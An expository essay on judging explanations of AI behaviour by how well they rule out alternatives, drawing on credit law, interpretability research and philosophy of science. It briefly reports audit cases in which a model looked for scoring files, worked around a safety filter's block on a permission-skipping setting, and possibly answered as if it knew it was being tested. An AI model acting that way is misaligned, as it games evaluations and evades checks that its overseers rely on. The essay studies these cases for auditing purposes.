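# Discriminativeness as a criterion for judging explanations of AI behaviour

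## Four kinds of explanation of AI behaviour, and the problem they share

The discriminativeness of an explanation of AI behaviour is the degree to which it fits the behaviour it explains and fails to fit specified alternatives. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant, "The model refused the loan because of the applicant's finances." This is true, since most of the information a loan model uses is financial. But it is also true of every other refusal the bank has sent, whether the problem was a missed payment, a new job or a large debt. Replacing "refused" with "approved" would make it fit an approval as well. The applicant therefore learns nothing from it about what counted against her.

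American lawmakers objected to letters of this sort long before banks used machine learning. A 1976 Senate report on amendments to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act said that refused applicants should be given reasons such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job, not just told that they fell short of the creditor's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* opens with this passage. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires specific reasons. According to *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), it is not enough for a creditor to cite its "internal standards or policies" or a failed credit score. Consumer Compliance Outlook adds that machine learning can make specific reasons harder to give, because a model's decision may depend on complex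 interrelationships among its inputs.

Besides loan applicants, Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* considers developers who debug a model, professionals who work alongside it and regulators who audit it. He distinguishes their questions about a model's functionality (the calculations inside it) from those about its behaviour (the outputs people see). Most explanations of language models are one of four kinds: a feature label describes one unit inside the model, an attribution accounts for one output, a rationale sets out a course of reasoning, and a self-report describes a state or disposition of the model.

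### Activations, features and their labels

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it writes an answer by predicting one token at a time. Between the tokens going in and the prediction coming out lie many layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and those numbers are the model's activations. They change with every input. (The model's weights, the numbers that do the computing, stay the same once training ends.)

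Nobody decides in advance what each activation should stand for, and reading activations one at a time reveals little. Many researchers suppose that a model represents concepts as directions, which are particular mixtures of many activations. A feature is such a direction, or sometimes a single unit, whose activation people take to stand for some property of the input or output. A model may have far more features than activations because the directions can overlap a little.

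To find the features, researchers record a model's activations and train a second network on them, a sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a strength fᵢ(x) for each feature in a large dictionary, and sets any negative value to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each in proportion to its strength:

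x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training penalises both the difference between x and x̂ and the total strength of the active features, which favours describing each token with few features. The largest dictionary held about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

Neither penalty depends on meaning, so training yields a numbered direction, or feature, with no description. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a short description of what it responds to, called the feature label. Anthropic reports that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English, and this feature is labelled with the bridge's name. The label "famous landmark"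 would also be true of it, but that label fits at least as well a feature in one of the smaller dictionaries that responds to tourist attractions in general, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats a label as a hypothesis. The critical test is whether the label separates the intended property from alternatives. To test a label on more texts than anyone could read, researchers use a judge model, a language model that predicts from the label which texts activate the feature. The value of the test depends heavily on the choice of texts. Feature labels mostly serve developers and safety researchers, who want to know what a model is representing while it works.

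### Attributions, rationales and self-reports

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one particular output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th token, and describes several ways to compute the scores. The simplest is to delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Other methods use gradients (how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the token's representation), fit a simple, readable model to the behaviour around that one input, or average a token's contribution over many combinations of tokens.

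In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a model classifies the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, and the explanation highlights the word "boring". For the refused loan, an attribution might give a missed payment a large score and income a score near zero. But scoring each input separately leaves out interactions between inputs. In Sun's fact-checking example, a name in the claim matters because the same name occurs in the evidence, and a list of separate scores can't show that match.

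Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users of attributions also differ in which errors they can tolerate. A loan applicant needs a list of factors without false positives, because she will act on it and the decision should change when she does. A scientist who uses a model to study protein interactions can tolerate some false positives and weed them out, but is hindered if the list omits a real factor.

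A rationale is text that the model itself writes. If John has five apples and gives two to Jane, a model asked how many he has left may write that John starts with five and that five minus two is three before it answers "three". Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Each token the model predicts depends on the tokens before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. People who use chatbots read rationales to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers read them for signs that a model is doing something it should not. The line between rationales and attributions is a bit blurred. Agarwal and colleagues also discuss models that list the important words of an input on request. Such a list looks like an attribution, but the model produces it the same way it produces a rationale.

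Self-reports are a model's answers to questions about itself. If the bank's model is a language model, an auditor can ask it, "Would you ever refuse someone because of her postcode?" The answer "no" is a claim about the model's disposition, so it covers applications that nobody has submitted yet. This makes self-reports attractive to anyone who has to approve a system before it goes into use.

Evaluators also ask models about their inner states. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's published account of its tests) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes one such conversation. A simulated user, supposedly a long-time meditator, asked the model about its consciousness and introspective access, and the model replied with careful remarks on what it could honestly report. Meanwhile, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions produced phrases such as "sophisticated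 manipulation test". Anthropic warns that the tool can make up details. Still, one would expect careful remarks both from a model that was reporting on itself and from a model that had taken the exchange for a test and wrote what suits a test.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two because many papers on natural language processing conflated them.

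Suppose that the bank's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, but gave as its rationale, "Her debts are high for someone on her income." A loan officer would find this rationale plausible, but it is unfaithful, and it hides the use of her postcode, which a check for discrimination would need to detect. Now suppose that a different model refused her because her car is old, and said so. This rationale is faithful, but most readers would find it baffling. US credit law requires the faithful kind. The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For example, a creditor must disclose "age of automobile" if it was the actual reason, even where the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

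The postcode case is the more dangerous of the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge. It is also easy to produce, because a text generator trained on human-written explanations will write convincing ones even though nothing in its training ties them to the model's decision. Agarwal and colleagues see a similar tendency in language models generally, since training on human text and human feedback makes them good at sounding like a person who reasons.

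Careful reading does little to show whether an explanation matches the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could see this, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility, and faithfulness needs its own tests. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation. The word causes some confusion because, in writing about hallucination, an output is called faithful when it agrees with what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes that sense from the faithfulness of reasoning.

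The explanation in the bank's original letter, "Because of the applicant's finances", is plausible. It is also faithful as far as it goes, provided the model did use her finances. Its fault is that it doesn't rule anything out.

### The criterion and the auditor

By this criterion, an explanation of AI behaviour is good only if it fits what it explains and fits the rivals less well. A rival is anything the explanation should rule out. For a feature label, the rival is another feature, and for an attribution, it is another answer. For a rationale, it may be another cause of the same answer, and for a self-report, it may be another disposition that would have produced the same reply. "Fit" and "rival" both need exact definitions, but credit law already contains a working version of the idea.

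The CFPB commentary describes two ways a creditor with a scoring system may choose its reasons for refusing an applicant. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The other is to make the same comparison with all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, both accurate, because they compare the applicant with different groups. Suppose she has a low income and a missed payment, and the people who only just passed also had low incomes. Her income sets her apart from the average applicant, but the missed payment may be all that sets her apart from those who only just passed.

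European law has moved in the same direction. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), describes a case in which an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that such a customer must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision and how, and that giving her the algorithm is not enough. It also held that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

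An auditor of AI systems usually has to tell harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour. If an explanation fits both equally well, she should be as unsure after reading it as she was before. If she acts on it, she is as likely to halt a harmless system or pass a harmful one as she would be without it.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it audited Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which certain labelled features were unusually active. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for files on how its task would be scored. But such a feature can also be active when the model only reads about manipulation or writes a story in which a character manipulates someone. The team therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the groups with innocent causes like these.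 Templeton and colleagues had given a similar warning about deception features, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

This kind of filtering rules out some rival explanations but leaves others. In another of Anthropic's transcripts, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a setting that skips permission checks into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a script that left room for the user to add the setting later. As it wrote the plan, features labelled with terms related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active. The labels alone suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong. The tool that puts activations into words produced a milder account, in which leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting round a check, but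 did not show that it thought this was wrong.

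## What it means for an explanation to rule out alternatives

An explanation of what a model did may have to rule out rival targets, rival explanations or rival outcomes. A rival target is something else that the explanation would describe equally well, such as another feature or another applicant's refusal. A rival explanation is a different account of the same behaviour. A rival outcome is an event that should not happen if the explanation is true.

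An explanation can exclude many outcomes without excluding rival explanations. Suppose a model works out how many apples John has left, and the explanation is that it subtracts the number he gave away from the number he started with. If John starts with nine apples and gives away four, any answer but five counts against this explanation. But a model that had memorised a table of small subtractions would also answer five, so the explanation doesn't exclude that rival account. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The subtraction explanation is behaviourally faithful to both models but explanatorily faithful to at most one.

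Feature labels can also fail to rule out rival explanations. The label "text about deceiving people" may separate one feature from every other feature in the dictionary, which rules out rival targets. But when the feature is active in a transcript, the model may be reading about a lie or preparing to tell one, and the label fits both accounts. Anthropic met this difficulty with its flagged transcripts. Conversely, if the bank explains that its model refused the applicant and that no loan officer was involved, it rules out a rival explanation, but what it says is equally true of every other automated refusal.

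### Outcomes that an explanation forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, described how he came to distrust explanations that always fit. In Vienna in 1919 he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper once told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper illustrated the problem with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men by feelings of inferiority, which made the first need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain them just as easily, by repression in the first man and sublimation in the second.

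Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to it would look slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night, and if the shift had been missing, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory is a "prohibition", and that the more it forbids, the better it is. In his view, confirming evidence counts only if the theory risked being refuted, and some theories take greater risks than others.

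It is easy to explain a chatbot's behaviour in Adler's way, with an explanation that fits opposite outcomes. "The model was trying to be helpful" fits a model that answers a user's question about medicines, because it gave her what she asked for, but it also fits a model that refuses, because it was protecting her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." His example is a mistake of his own. Someone in a chatroom said that a friend had called an ambulance for sudden chest pains, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that paramedics always had to take such patients to hospital. He reconciled this with the story by supposing that the paramedics must have been sure nothing was wrong, but the friend had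 made the story up.

His theory of ambulances did forbid something. The fault was in how he used it, because when he heard that the forbidden event had happened, he changed the theory to fit. Popper called this a "conventionalist stratagem". An auditor with a precise explanation of a model can make the same mistake if she finds a new excuse each time the model departs from it.

### Details that do no work

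Myths can also forbid outcomes, as the physicist David Deutsch pointed out in his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*. In the Greek myth of the seasons, a marriage contract compels Persephone to return to Hades every year, and her mother Demeter's sadness makes the earth cold. If this were true, winter would come everywhere at once, so a single report of a warm Australian January would refute the myth. The myth is testable, but it's still a bad explanation because its details are easy to change. Persephone could instead have escaped and be coming back each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his realm and venting the heat to the surface. This version accounts for the same seasons and is just as testable. And if the Greeks had known about Australia's warm January, they could have decided that Demeter's sadness drives the heat into the other hemisphere.

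The explanation of the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be adjusted in this way. Surfaces tilted away from a source of heat receive less of it, and the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing in the same direction. Both facts are known independently of the seasons. If both hemispheres had summer at the same time, no small change to the theory could account for it. Deutsch calls such explanations hard to vary.

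Popper asks which events a theory forbids, while Deutsch asks whether someone could replace parts of the theory and still account for the same events. Suppose a chatbot declines to write an insulting email, and the explanation is that it cares about the recipient's dignity. Someone could replace "dignity" with "privacy" or "the company's reputation" and predict much the same refusals.

An explanation can be bad in this sense and still be true. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. An explanation's truth never changes, but its quality depends on what else people know at the time, and a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. "The model's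 weights produced the refusal" is true but useless, because it applies to every refusal. "The model refused her because of a missed payment" may turn out to be false, but it is a much better explanation to start from.

### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, unlike Popper and Deutsch, made the quality of an explanation depend on the question someone asked. He called explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context" (quoted in Schuster and Boge, 2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*). The context includes the contrast class, the set of rivals against which someone judges the explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) places the idea that people explain by contrast at the core of both van Fraassen's theory and Peter Lipton's. On this view, "why P?" is usually short for "why P rather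 than Q?"

In a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", the choice of Q changes what counts as an answer. The answer to "Why did the model refuse her rather than her neighbour?" is a difference between two applicants, which might be a missed payment. The answer to "Why did the model refuse her rather than offer a smaller loan?" is a difference between two decisions. The missed payment may not explain that difference, and the answer may be that the bank makes no small loans. A contrast class can therefore contain rival targets or rival outcomes. The two comparison groups in the CFPB's commentary are also contrast classes.

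A contrastive answer only has to distinguish P from Q and may leave every other possibility open, whereas Popper valued a theory for how much it ruled out. A badly chosen Q makes the task too easy. For example, almost any label will distinguish a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from a feature for cookery.

### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

So far an explanation has either excluded a rival or failed to. In practice most evidence only makes a rival less likely, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. For an observation E, an explanation H and a rival H′, it is

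LR = P(E | H) / P(E | H′)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if explanation H is true, divided by its probability if the alternative H′ is true. A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 favours H′, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. Multiplying the prior odds of H against H′ by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, surveys the logarithm of this quantity, which he calls the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence give the final log-odds, and weights from independent observations add up. Good had used the measure as a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, who named its unit the ban after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' sheets were printed. A deciban, or a tenth of a ban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good describes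 it as roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is about three decibans.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded (1/3 against 1/6), so it adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other number is only 4/5 as probable if the die is loaded, so it subtracts about 1 deciban.

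Now suppose an auditor has two explanations of a refused loan. According to H, the model has learned to refuse people from the applicant's own postcode. According to H′, it uses the postcode only to estimate how poor the district is. The difference matters, because under H the harm stops at one district and under H′ it reaches every poor one. She deletes the postcode from the application, and the refusal flips to an approval. Say that this had a probability of 0.9 under H. Under H′ it was slightly less probable, 0.85, because the rest of the form sometimes gives away how poor the district is. Then

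LR = 0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06, and log₂ 1.06 ≈ 0.08 bits

This is about a quarter of a deciban, well below what Good thought anyone could notice. If the auditor started at even odds, she should now be about 51% confident in H.

She could swap the postcode for that of an equally poor district across town instead of deleting it. Under H, the refusal should still flip with probability 0.9, but under H′ nothing relevant has changed, so the probability is perhaps 0.1. If the refusal flips, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, or 3.2 bits, and her confidence in H rises from 50% to 90%.

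She can work out in advance which test is worth running. Turing judged a codebreaking method by its expected weight of evidence, the average over its possible results. If H is true, the deletion flips the refusal nine times in ten, and each flip gives 0.0825 bits of evidence for H. One time in ten it doesn't, which gives 0.585 bits against H, because a failure to flip is likelier under H′ (0.15 against 0.1). The average is 0.9 × 0.0825 − 0.1 × 0.585, or about 0.016 bits. For the swap it is 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17, or about 2.5 bits. She would need about 160 independent deletions to expect as much evidence as from one swap.

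### A discriminating explanation and a discriminating test

The two explanations stayed the same throughout this example. Both are discriminating, since each is specific and rules out things the other allows. But they happen to predict the same result for the deletion, so an auditor who stopped there would still lack a test that distinguishes them.

Even a good test can't support an explanation that doesn't predict a particular result. Someone could change an applicant's income, then the applicant's payment record, and learn exactly which of them had affected the model's decision. The explanation "because of the applicant's finances" would fit either finding.

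Deutsch uses "crucial test" only for an experiment that decides between at least two good explanations of the same thing. Ideally, every possible result causes problems for all but one of them. He argues that when a theory has no good rival, a failed prediction is a problem for it but doesn't refute it, because an assumption about the experiment may be wrong. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. Experiments on models depend on such assumptions too. For example, a model trained without blank postcodes may behave oddly when given one, whatever it normally does with postcodes.

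### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that a large likelihood ratio can accompany very poor evidence. She requires that the hypothesis agree with the data and that it would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. The deletion clearly fails the second requirement, because H would have passed the deletion test 85% of the time if H′ were true.

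The swap does better against H′, but H can be false in other ways. Mayo borrows an example about swans from the Bayesians she is criticising. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black and agrees well with the claim that 90% of them are white, so the likelihood ratio between the two claims is infinite. But nobody has tested the 90% figure. If 30% of a large sample were white, the ratio would still be infinite in favour of the 90% claim, even though that claim would be wrong. Mayo uses the term "non-exhaustive contrastivism" for the mistake of taking data as good evidence for a claim because they favour it over one rival, when the two claims don't cover all the possibilities.

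The auditor could easily mistake evidence that favours H over H′ for evidence that favours H over every alternative. The model may be erratic, so that any edit to this application flips the decision with a probability of 0.9. The flip after the postcode swap would still favour H over H′ by nine to one, but it wouldn't favour H over the erratic model. To distinguish those two, she would have to change something that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's phone number, and see whether the decision stayed the same.

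Mayo also wants to know how the auditor arrived at the result. Mayo (2018) uses the slogan "bad evidence, no test" for a method that was practically bound to find agreement. One of her cases is a Duke University model that was supposed to match cancer patients to chemotherapies, and over 100 patients signed up for its trials. A student on the project had objected that the developers kept only the samples that fitted best and removed more than half of the originals. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data properly separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

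Suppose an auditor deletes twenty cues from a prompt, one at a time. None of them drives the answer, but each deletion has an independent 10% chance of flipping it, so she has an 88% chance of finding at least one apparent cause. If deleting a real cause would flip the answer with a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio for the cue she reports is 9, the same as if she had tested only that cue. A Bayesian can correct for this by assigning low starting odds to a cue picked out of twenty, but anyone who reads only the ratio will miss the correction.

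Mayo cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that every hypothesis has a rival according to which things just had to turn out the way they did. This rival gives the data a probability of one, so no hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. It is also what Deutsch means by easy to vary, since a version of it is available for any data.

These writers disagree widely about what the swapped postcode shows. For Good, the flip multiplies the odds on H by nine, and the auditor's other attempts don't alter that number. For Mayo, the flip is weak evidence until the auditor has checked whether the model is erratic and said how many other things she tried. Deutsch denies that results ever support a theory. He would count the flip only as a problem for H′, and as a tentative refutation of H′ if H is otherwise a good explanation. Popper would go a little further and call H corroborated, because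 it survived a serious attempt to refute it. For van Fraassen, H explains what the auditor wants explained only if she asked why this district fared worse than an equally poor one.

### Weight of evidence as a design for machine explanations

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used Good's measure to build a method for explaining classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of several classes. They began with five principles drawn from research on how people explain things. An explanation should be contrastive, giving the reason for one answer over another, and exhaustive, covering every answer the model did not give. It should also come in simple parts, use quantities that are easy to understand, and include only the most relevant facts. They observed that most existing methods address only why an input points to the answer given.

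In the simplest case, a doctor knows that a fever doubles the odds of flu. The weight of evidence is log 2, and it carries no information about how common flu is. With several symptoms e₁, …, eₙ and a named rival h′, the weight splits into a sum:

woe(h/h′ : e) = Σᵢ log [ P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h) / P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h′) ]

Each term is the contribution of one symptom, given the symptoms already counted.

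When a model chooses among hundreds of diagnoses, evidence for flu against all the others at once would be hard to interpret, so the method rules out classes in stages. It might first show why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favoured flu over other viral diseases. At each stage the user sees the starting odds and how much each symptom, or group of symptoms, raises or lowers them. If no natural grouping exists, the method searches for a split that the evidence strongly supports and that removes about half of the remaining classes, so the number of stages grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

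Each stage compares two sets that together contain every remaining class, which avoids Mayo's problem for the model's answers but not for rival explanations of how the model computes them. The method needs the probability of each input given each class. Most classifiers don't provide this, so a second model has to estimate it from the classifier's predictions. The estimates could be right about which inputs go with which answers without matching the steps inside the classifier. They are also hard to obtain for complex data such as images.

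Ten machine learning practitioners tried the tool on a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven accurately answered questions about why the model had not chosen certain categories, and said that a one-shot explanation could not have answered such questions. Seven participants struggled with the starting probabilities in the tutorial, and two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative input value. The study had only ten participants and no statistical comparison, so it is evidence that practitioners can use contrastive explanations, but not that they understand models better with them than with ordinary attributions.

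### Completeness, robustness and uniqueness

An explanation can discriminate well without being complete. "She missed a payment in March" omits nearly everything about the bank's model, but it may be just what separates the rejected applicant from those who narrowly passed. A printout of all the model's weights would be complete, but Schuster and Boge note that a complete description, though the most faithful explanation, is too complex for anyone to understand. The applicant could not use the printout to find out why she was rejected.

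Schuster and Boge say robustness requires different methods to give the same explanation in comparable contexts, and a single method to give consistent explanations of related cases. They warn that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. Agreement can also be uninformative. If three attribution methods all rank income first for every applicant, approved or refused, their explanations are robust but rule out no alternatives.

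Uniqueness is a stricter criterion than discriminativeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations, which other explanations match to varying degrees. An explanation can be discriminative without being unique, because it only has to beat the rivals in a stated contrast class. For example, "She missed a payment" and "her credit score fell after the missed payment" may both separate the refused applicant from those who narrowly passed. If the second explanation is added to the contrast class of the first, the auditor must also determine whether the model used the payment record or the score.

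## Whether a good explanation must rule out alternatives, and whether that is enough

The argument that a good explanation must rule out its rivals has three premises:

1. An explanation earns credit only from evidence.
2. Evidence favours an explanation over a rival only if the evidence is more probable under the explanation.
3. An explanation that predicts whatever its rival predicts can gain no such evidence.

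It follows that an explanation deserves no more credit than a rival that makes the same predictions. For instance, an auditor who has only seen a model answer arithmetic problems about John's apples has no reason yet to say that it subtracts rather than uses a memorised table. All three premises are open to dispute.

Some properties seem to make an explanation better before anyone has tested it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list a dozen properties that they regard as signs of truth, including simplicity. For example, "the model subtracts" is simpler than "the model subtracts, except when the answer is 7,431, which it looks up". If nobody has tried a sum with that answer, no evidence favours either explanation, but it is still reasonable to prefer the first. A Bayesian can account for this by giving the simpler explanation better starting odds. But simplicity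 is no sign that an explanation has explained anything, since "because of the applicant's finances" is very simple and explains little. The premise should therefore be that only evidence can raise confidence in an explanation *beyond its starting odds*. The conclusion is then weaker, because an explanation that makes all the same predictions as its rival may still be more reasonable to believe, though not because of any observation.

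The premise about probability has a problem with rival explanations made to fit the results, of the kind Barnard described. Suppose an auditor predicts that swapping the postcode will flip a refusal with a probability of 0.9. She tries it ten times, and the refusal flips every time except the fourth. Someone then proposes that the refusal was bound to flip on exactly those nine trials. The result has a probability of 1 under this rival and about 0.039 under the auditor's explanation, so the likelihood ratio is about 26 to 1 in the rival's favour. Yet most people would say the trials went well for the auditor.

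A Bayesian would answer that ten trials have 1,024 possible sequences of results, each with its own rival explanation made to fit it. If all these rivals together start with as much probability as the auditor's explanation, each starts 1,024 times behind it. After the trials, the surviving rival is still behind by about 40 to 1, because the evidence favoured it but not by enough to make up for its low starting probability. Mayo would deny that the evidence favoured the rival at all, since only the auditor's prediction could have failed. In practice, on either view the auditor should run an eleventh trial, for which the rival has no prediction until someone adds one.

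Whether the remaining premise holds depends on what the two explanations are supposed to predict. They may predict the same answers from a model but different calculations leading to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network's computation exactly and change it at any point. With that access, very few pairs of explanations share all their predictions. Someone who sees only the outputs will more often find that two explanations predict the same thing. Evidence that can't separate two explanations can still count against a third. For example, a run of correct answers favours both subtraction and the memorised table over the explanation that the model guesses.

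### One mechanism behind many behaviours

Some of the best explanations in science apply to many different phenomena. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that people come to understand the world by reducing the number of facts they have to accept without explanation. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. He holds that the best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. One of his examples is Mendel's genetics. A gene comes in two versions, one dominant, and a parent is equally likely to pass on either of its two copies. Given the parents' genes, one can then calculate the expected proportion of offspring with a trait. The same pattern works for a different trait once the names are changed.

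Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from AI is the induction head, a component that continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. There is evidence that language models reuse these components in many tasks. "An induction head copied it" may therefore be true of both a surname in a story and a variable name in a program. If the alternatives to be ruled out are other outputs, this explanation does as badly as the bank's letter, because it fits them all.

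A general explanation, unlike one that fits any outcome, implies a particular result once someone fills in the details. If two pea plants each carry one copy of each version of a gene, Mendel's pattern implies that about a quarter of their offspring will show the recessive trait, and a large crop in which half did would count against it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Pettifer" and has just reached "Mrs" again, the induction head should favour "Pettifer". But "because of her finances" implies neither a refusal nor an approval, even when the details of the applicant's finances are filled in. Kitcher calls patterns that make heavy demands on their instances stringent, and he counts stringency towards unifying power because otherwise a pattern that could yield any conclusion would count as the most unifying. General explanations can therefore rule out alternatives, provided that the alternatives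 are other outcomes and not other things that the same mechanism explains.

Kitcher also proposed a rule against argument patterns that could yield any sentence if someone relaxed the instructions for filling them in. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, shows that this rule gets some cases wrong. For example, a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. This is a decent explanation, but the rule bans it because its logical form could yield any conclusion. The rule also permits "this is bigger than the moon, therefore this is bigger than the moon", which explains nothing even though it rules out every conclusion except that something is bigger than the moon.

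Unification can also be a source of evidence. According to Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, a theory unifies phenomena when it makes them informative about each other, and this adds to its support. Suppose a researcher thinks that a single component repeats both surnames in stories and variable names in code, while a colleague thinks that two unrelated components do it. They examine a copy of the model saved halfway through training, and both give each ability an even chance of having appeared by then. They find both. Each finding alone has a probability of 0.5 under either account and so favours neither. But if one component is responsible, the abilities arrive together, and the probability of finding both is 0.5, against 0.25 if they arrive independently. The pair of findings favours the single component by two to one, or one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call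 this surplus co-explanation and define it as

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / Πᵢ P(xᵢ | E) ]

where E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations. With base-2 logarithms it is one bit for the single component and zero for the pair.

Myrvold's later paper, *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2022), distinguishes making phenomena informative about one another from explaining what they have in common by a shared origin. It argues that for a Bayesian only the first, mutual information, adds support. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid object in *Unification and Surprise* that Myrvold counts too little as evidence, and they would include observations from outside the theory's intended domain. Gijsbers goes further than Myrvold and argues that unifying power matters to explanation only to the extent that it gives a reason for belief. If Gijsbers is right, general explanations need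 no exemption from the argument about evidence.

### Two true causes

Suppose a loan applicant has missed a payment and has a very large debt, and the model would have refused her for either one alone. "She missed a payment" and "her debt is too large" are then both correct explanations of the refusal. If they count as rivals, both fail the criterion, because neither rules out the other.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, deals with this problem in a paper about language models that explain human decisions. An account may name several causes, but it must state how they are related, for instance whether they compete or contribute jointly. Applied to the loan, this turns two compatible explanations into five incompatible ones. They differ in what the model should decide when the auditor edits the application:

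| Explanation | Missed payment removed | Debt removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the missed payment matters | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Only the debt matters | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Either is enough for a refusal | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| A refusal needs both | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Neither matters | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

An auditor who removed one factor at a time would get two refusals and might well conclude that neither factor mattered. She has to remove both to find out that either one was enough for a refusal. The applicant also needs to know this, because paying off the debt alone will not get her the loan.

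### Explanations without a contrast

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, finds contrasts useful but denies that every explanation is contrastive. An applicant may simply ask why she got her result. Räz argues that if the model is simple enough, a full description of it is a full answer. Suppose the bank's model adds a point for each year in a job, subtracts three for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least two points. This rule explains her refusal without comparing her with anybody. Räz would also accept a bare statement of the data the model used about her as a partial explanation.

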